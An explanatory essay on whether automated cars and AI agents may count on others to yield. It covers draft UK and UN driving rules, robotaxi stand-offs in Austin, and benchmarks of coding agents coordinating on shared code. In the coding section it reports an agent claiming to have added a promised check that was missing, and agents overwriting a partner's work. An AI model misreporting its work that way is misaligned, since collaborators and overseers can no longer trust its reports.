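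The standard doesn't set values for these. Two companies could both follow it even if one assumed that drivers respond within one second and the other assumed two. For the same merge, the first company's cars would need a gap of 45.9 metres and the second's would need 72.9 metres. The standard therefore helps an inspector see what a company has assumed, but someone still has to decide whether the assumption is good enough.

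Some unlawful behaviour is foreseeable, such as the Prius driver's speeding in San Francisco. The principle of reliance lets a careful driver expect others to obey the rules until something suggests that they won't. An engineer who knows from recordings that a certain share of drivers speed on a particular road has that evidence before the car sets off. It is unclear how far courts would hold a company to that knowledge.

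### May a car edge through a crowd?

In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether it could ever be acceptable to program a car to "edge through" pedestrians, which would put anyone who didn't move at some risk of injury. They asked because pedestrians may keep blocking a car that always stops.

Some respondents thought it could never be right to program a car to put pedestrians at risk. Others worried that a car that couldn't edge forward would get stuck, because human drivers sometimes have to move slowly through a crowd.

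Here too, a car can be safe even if people don't move, though it may need them to move to make progress. At half a metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 13 centimetres. It could creep forward at that speed and stop whenever someone stayed in its way. Standing in front of it would still be unpleasant, and a foot could get under a wheel, but the car wouldn't depend on a threat of injury to make people move. It also wouldn't get past someone determined to block it.

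Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't directly settle what a driver may assume about others. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on how to apply the Act, explains that a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government can authorise it. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them.

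The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which the government regards as higher than that of the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted a higher standard, but one respondent warned that this could make cars so cautious that human drivers became more aggressive around them.

None of the ten draft principles covers edging through pedestrians or how far a car may rely on others to yield, but several are relevant. Under these, cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave in ways that others understand, minimise risk to other road users, and be considerate around pedestrians. Using the risk of injury to clear a path would be hard to reconcile with these principles, but creeping forward and always stopping in time might be acceptable. Under the Highway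 Code, the rules never give drivers the right of way and only advise them when to give way to others. This is close to the third rule of RSS.

Under another draft principle, developers who use human driving data to show that a car drives safely should use data that represents British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This makes sense for deciding how the car itself should drive, but it would be a mistake to predict other people from the same data, because it leaves out the drunk, distracted and reckless drivers who are least likely to yield.

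The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

### The UN regulation

Britain wants its standard to match a new United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

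According to the British consultation, the regulation requires automated cars to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The forum also produced a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes its requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Like RSS, this requirement concerns crashes the system causes, not every crash it is involved in.

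The driver who hits another car from behind isn't always the one who caused the crash, as the 12-metre merge shows. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal from the engineering body SAE to clarify in the official guidance what counts as causing a collision. Manufacturers would have to analyse the root cause of any collision during their road tests or the approval tests. If their system had played a part, they would have to show how they had fixed the problem before getting approval. This analysis could reveal that the system had wrongly predicted that someone would yield.

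The UN regulation also covers cars that disrupt traffic unreasonably, and a strict reading could rule out any merge that makes someone else slow down. Britain proposed guidance in April 2026 to prevent that reading, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It would confirm that a car may take part in normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road, even when other road users have to adjust their speed. The proposal therefore accepts some relying on others to make room as part of ordinary driving, but its summary gives no limit on how hard they may have to brake.

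The draft UN regulation is unlikely to specify what a manufacturer may assume about other drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a report from the forum's March session, where Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on company safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify its own assumptions about other drivers, and an approval authority would have to judge them.

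This lets manufacturers adapt to local driving, but it also lets them choose assumptions that make their cars look safe. An authority could check by asking how often real drivers brake later or more gently than the safety case assumes. Experts were still revising the guidance in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, with an agenda that includes interactions with other road users and the assessment of competent and careful driving.

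## What happens when two machines each expect the other to yield?

Planners that count on other drivers to make room learned to expect this from people, who usually do. As robotaxi fleets grow, more of the vehicles they meet are also driven by software, which may expect the robotaxis to yield.

### Two leaders or two followers

The 2016 planner by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues treats its own car as the leader and the other driver as the follower. Suppose two cars with planners like this approach a narrow gap from opposite ends. Each planner calculates that if its own car goes, the other's best response is to wait, so both cars go. Each plan makes sense given its forecast, but the forecasts contradict each other. If engineers instead make both cars followers, each planner predicts that the other car will go, so neither moves.

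As before, g is the gain from going first and L is the loss in a crash. The payoffs are listed below, with the ego car's first.

| | Other car plans as follower | Other car plans as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car plans as follower | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| Ego car plans as leader | g, 0 | −L, −L |

This is the game of chicken again, except that the players are now the companies that write the software. A company gains by programming its cars to go first if every other company's cars yield, but it can't make them yield.

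Even a few such cars can make a forecast learned from people unreliable. In the earlier example, going is worthwhile only if the other driver yields more than about 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose people yield 99.95 per cent of the time and machines that plan as leaders never yield. If these machines make up a fraction q of the vehicles, the overall rate of yielding is 0.9995(1 − q). This falls below the threshold once q exceeds about 0.0005, or one vehicle in 2,000. Robotaxis could easily be more common than that in the districts where they pick up most of their passengers.

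The calculation assumes that neither car can stop, but in most encounters both have time to stop at first. Suppose each car is 30 metres from the conflict zone and travelling at 10 metres per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, each needs 14.5 metres to stop, so it has about a second and a half to detect that the other isn't slowing. If both detect this in time, both brake and end up in a stand-off instead of a crash.

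The stand-off can then repeat. Each car detects that the other has stopped, predicts that it is yielding, and sets off, but the other sets off too. Two cars with identical software in mirror-image positions could repeat this indefinitely, because each does whatever the other does. Small, accidental differences in timing would normally break the pattern.

### Partners that learned different habits

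Two machines can also get in each other's way when neither gains by going first. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated an ambulance coming up behind two automated cars on a two-lane road. Both cars had to clear a path, but one followed American rules and moved right, while the other followed Indian rules and moved left.

GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, made the driving decisions. The researchers trained one copy further on questions and answers about American rules and another on questions and answers about Indian rules. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described each road scene in words, and each copy then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, and in 2 of 40 when both cars used the original GPT-3.5.

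Hammond and colleagues call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously. The result was also close to inevitable, since the researchers taught the cars incompatible rules and gave them no way to communicate. They didn't report how often two copies trained on the same country's rules failed, so some of the failures might have come from the extra training. A real robotaxi in Texas would follow Texas rules, whoever built it. The experiment is more relevant to situations the law doesn't settle, where cars from different companies may behave differently because of their engineers' choices or training data.

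Training can produce such habits without anyone choosing them. Engineers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies settle on a way of coordinating, and nothing in their training prepares them for a partner who does it differently. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen and block each other unless one steps aside. Self-play agents did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human players did better with people than the self-play agents did.

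A year later, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a training method for zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a new partner without first practising together or agreeing on a rule. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But agents from different pairs have probably settled on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which each could identify without prior agreement because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

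Other-Play shuffles the labels of equivalent options during training, so an agent can't learn to rely on its partner choosing, say, lever four. It can still rely on a lever that differs from the others, as the tenth does. On a narrow street, the equivalent would be a difference that both cars can detect, such as a passing place directly behind one of them.

### Robotaxis that block each other

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocking one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported that a Waymo and a Zoox had met head-on and that a Tesla Cybercab was also involved. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab backed up to make room. The vehicles moved back and forth several times without clearing the street.

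The site attributes the deadlock to the companies' separate software, which has no way of negotiating who goes first. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the same encounter, Herger (2026) suggests that the cars' training prepared them for erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' guesses based on a video. The Waymo seems to have acted as a leader and the Cybercab as a follower, which would normally settle which of two cars goes first. With three cars on such a narrow street, one car's retreat may not have cleared a path for the others.

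Another stand-off in Austin, the following month, began with a simple driving error. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. A Waymo turned right at traffic lights into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as another Waymo came up behind it. This could have happened without any of the cars wrongly predicting whether another would yield. But the Cybercab couldn't back away, so a fallback that involves reversing would have failed.

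Using the same software doesn't prevent such encounters. In December 2025, three Waymos got stuck at a dead end in San Francisco's North Beach district, Carscoops reported. The nose of one touched the side of another while the third waited. A Waymo employee had to come and clear the street.

Like the YouTube footage that Brown's team analysed, these videos don't show how often such failures happen. They also don't show whether each car's software predicted that the other car would yield. Investigators would need the companies' logs to find that out.

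### Coding agents that misjudge their partners

Researchers have much better data on coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software) because they can run the same task repeatedly and read what the agents wrote to each other. When two agents work on a program at the same time, each usually edits its own copy, and a tool then merges the changes. If both changed the same code, or one changed something the other's work depends on, the merged program may fail.

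In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add one feature to the same existing program. Neither agent could see its partner's assignment or edits, but the two could exchange messages at any time. The features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing some of the same code. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half as often as a single agent adding both features. In a test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

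The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely to find the causes. The most common was a wrong expectation about a partner, which they found in 21 cases (42 per cent). In these, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if it weren't happening. For example, two agents told each other exactly what they would add to the same file, and one then wrote its part as if the other's code wouldn't exist. The number of cases is small, and the researchers had to use their judgement to classify them.

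In another 32 per cent, an agent failed to do something it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at a particular place in the code and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. This is more like the merging car, since the agent's partner had relied on the promise and its work would succeed only if the agent did its part. The remaining failures came from poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

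Newer models had similar trouble. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since surpassed by later ones. In 50 of their tasks, two people asked for changes that conflicted in the code, although a single solution could satisfy both.

| How the agents worked | Both requests satisfied |
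|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% |
| Two agents at once, with the best messaging method | 32% |

The improvement from awareness alone could be due to chance. Six other combinations of models and coding tools showed the same pattern. Their average success rate fell from 60 per cent for one agent to 19 per cent for two that were unaware of each other.

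The agents mostly discussed the right parts of the code, but they checked for messages too late. They left about a third of the messages unread and read less than a quarter before they started editing. In some runs, the two agents agreed on a good design, but each left the merging to the other and neither did it, which is the same failure as two cars each waiting for the other to go.

These success rates don't show how often agents clash in everyday work, because the researchers picked tasks that would make them clash. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) deliberately changed code that an agent's work depended on, without telling the agent, and the combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. When they instead had agents redo 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites, combining the agents' work caused a new failure in only one of 834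 runs. However, human developers had already reviewed the original changes and probably removed most conflicts between them, so agents might clash more often on new requests.

### Letting the machines talk

Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents want exactly the same outcome, one can tell the others directly what it will do and they can follow, because none of them gains by lying. That would have cleared a path for the simulated ambulance. At a narrow gap, though, each car does better by going first, so both might announce at the same moment that they are going.

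A safer system would let a car go only after the other had promised to wait. If the request or the promise got lost, both cars would wait, which would delay them but not cause a crash. The cars would still have to keep their promises, which the coding agents often failed to do. *AECP* (2026) proposes a system that records what each coding agent has committed to and checks its work against the record. Before entering the gap, a car could similarly check that the other was slowing, but then it would have to wait for much the same evidence as it would without any message.

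The timing and content of messages matter too. In *CooperBench*, 29 per cent of pairs had conflicting edits when an agent shared a plan in its first message, compared with 51 per cent when none did. Messages in general reduced such conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. Xia and colleagues prevented 82 per cent of failures by giving agents an accurate description of a change that was already complete. Two cars approaching a gap, by contrast, can only share plans, which may change. Messages between cars also can't settle priority with cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers, so each car would need another way to do that.

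### Rules that break a tie

With a fixed rule, machines don't have to negotiate. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each coding agent a separate part of the program and deciding in advance the order in which to merge their work. It argues that agents work so fast that a warning about a clash comes too late. Results from Mediratta and colleagues support this. Having the agents take turns raised success from 16 to 54 per cent. Agents also succeeded in 61 per cent of runs when they agreed on which of them owned the contested code, compared with 29 per cent when they didn't, although the tasks where they could agree may have been easier.

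Even when the agents took turns, the second sometimes overwrote the first one's work. It did so more often when it could see the history of edits, apparently because it treated the earlier changes as mistakes. Mediratta and colleagues also consider turn-taking impractical when hundreds of agents share a program. This limit matters less on the road, where only a few vehicles want the same space at once.

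Small measurement errors can make a rule such as "first to arrive goes first" fail. Suppose one car arrives 0.05 seconds before the other, and each car's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Each car then gets the order wrong 31 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both go in 21 per cent of encounters and both wait in another 21 per cent.

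Engineers could make this much safer by having each car claim priority only if it seems to have arrived at least 0.3 seconds before the other. With the same errors, both cars would then go in only about one in 700,000 encounters. But in more than 99 per cent of encounters this close, neither car would claim priority, so they would need another way to decide which goes first.

### Waiting for a random time

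Random waiting could settle these ties. When two devices on an early Ethernet network transmitted at once, each waited a random time before trying again, so they were unlikely to clash repeatedly.

Suppose two stopped cars each choose a waiting time at random between 0 and 5 seconds, and each needs half a second to detect that the other has started moving. Both set off if their waiting times differ by less than half a second, which has a probability of

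1 − (1 − 0.5/5)² = 0.19.

If that happens, they stop and choose again. The chance of failing three times in a row is 0.19³, or about 0.7 per cent. On average, the first car moves after 1.7 seconds. This method would also work for two cars with identical software, as long as they generate different random numbers.

A random wait before setting off is suitable only for cars that are stopped or moving slowly, since they must still be able to stop when both set off. The rule also rewards cheating, because a company whose cars always waited 0 seconds would nearly always go first against cars that followed it. If a second company did the same, the two companies' cars would set off together every time, just as two copies of the Bully strategy both keep going. People at the junction might also mistake a random pause for an offer to let them go.

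### Publishing a shared convention

A published convention can settle many cases before the cars meet, and human drivers can follow it too. Under California law, when two vehicles meet on a hill where the road is too narrow for them to pass, the one going downhill must yield, and back up if necessary. Robotaxi companies could agree on a similar rule for level streets, under which the car closer to a passing place backs up. They would all have to adopt the same rule, and it would have to cover cases where another car is waiting behind.

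Existing rules can also replace help from people. Waymo's cars normally ask remote staff for guidance at traffic lights that aren't working. When a whole section of a city lost power, the requests quickly overwhelmed the staff, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said the company had learned that its cars should sometimes go ahead without an answer and treat the junction as a four-way stop. American drivers already know the four-way stop rule, and rival companies can program their cars to follow it without sharing software.

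Even the familiar rule of yielding to the car on the right can produce a deadlock like the one at the German T-junction, if four cars arrive together and each has another on its right. Four robotaxis would need an agreed way to choose which goes first, and having each wait a random time would be enough.
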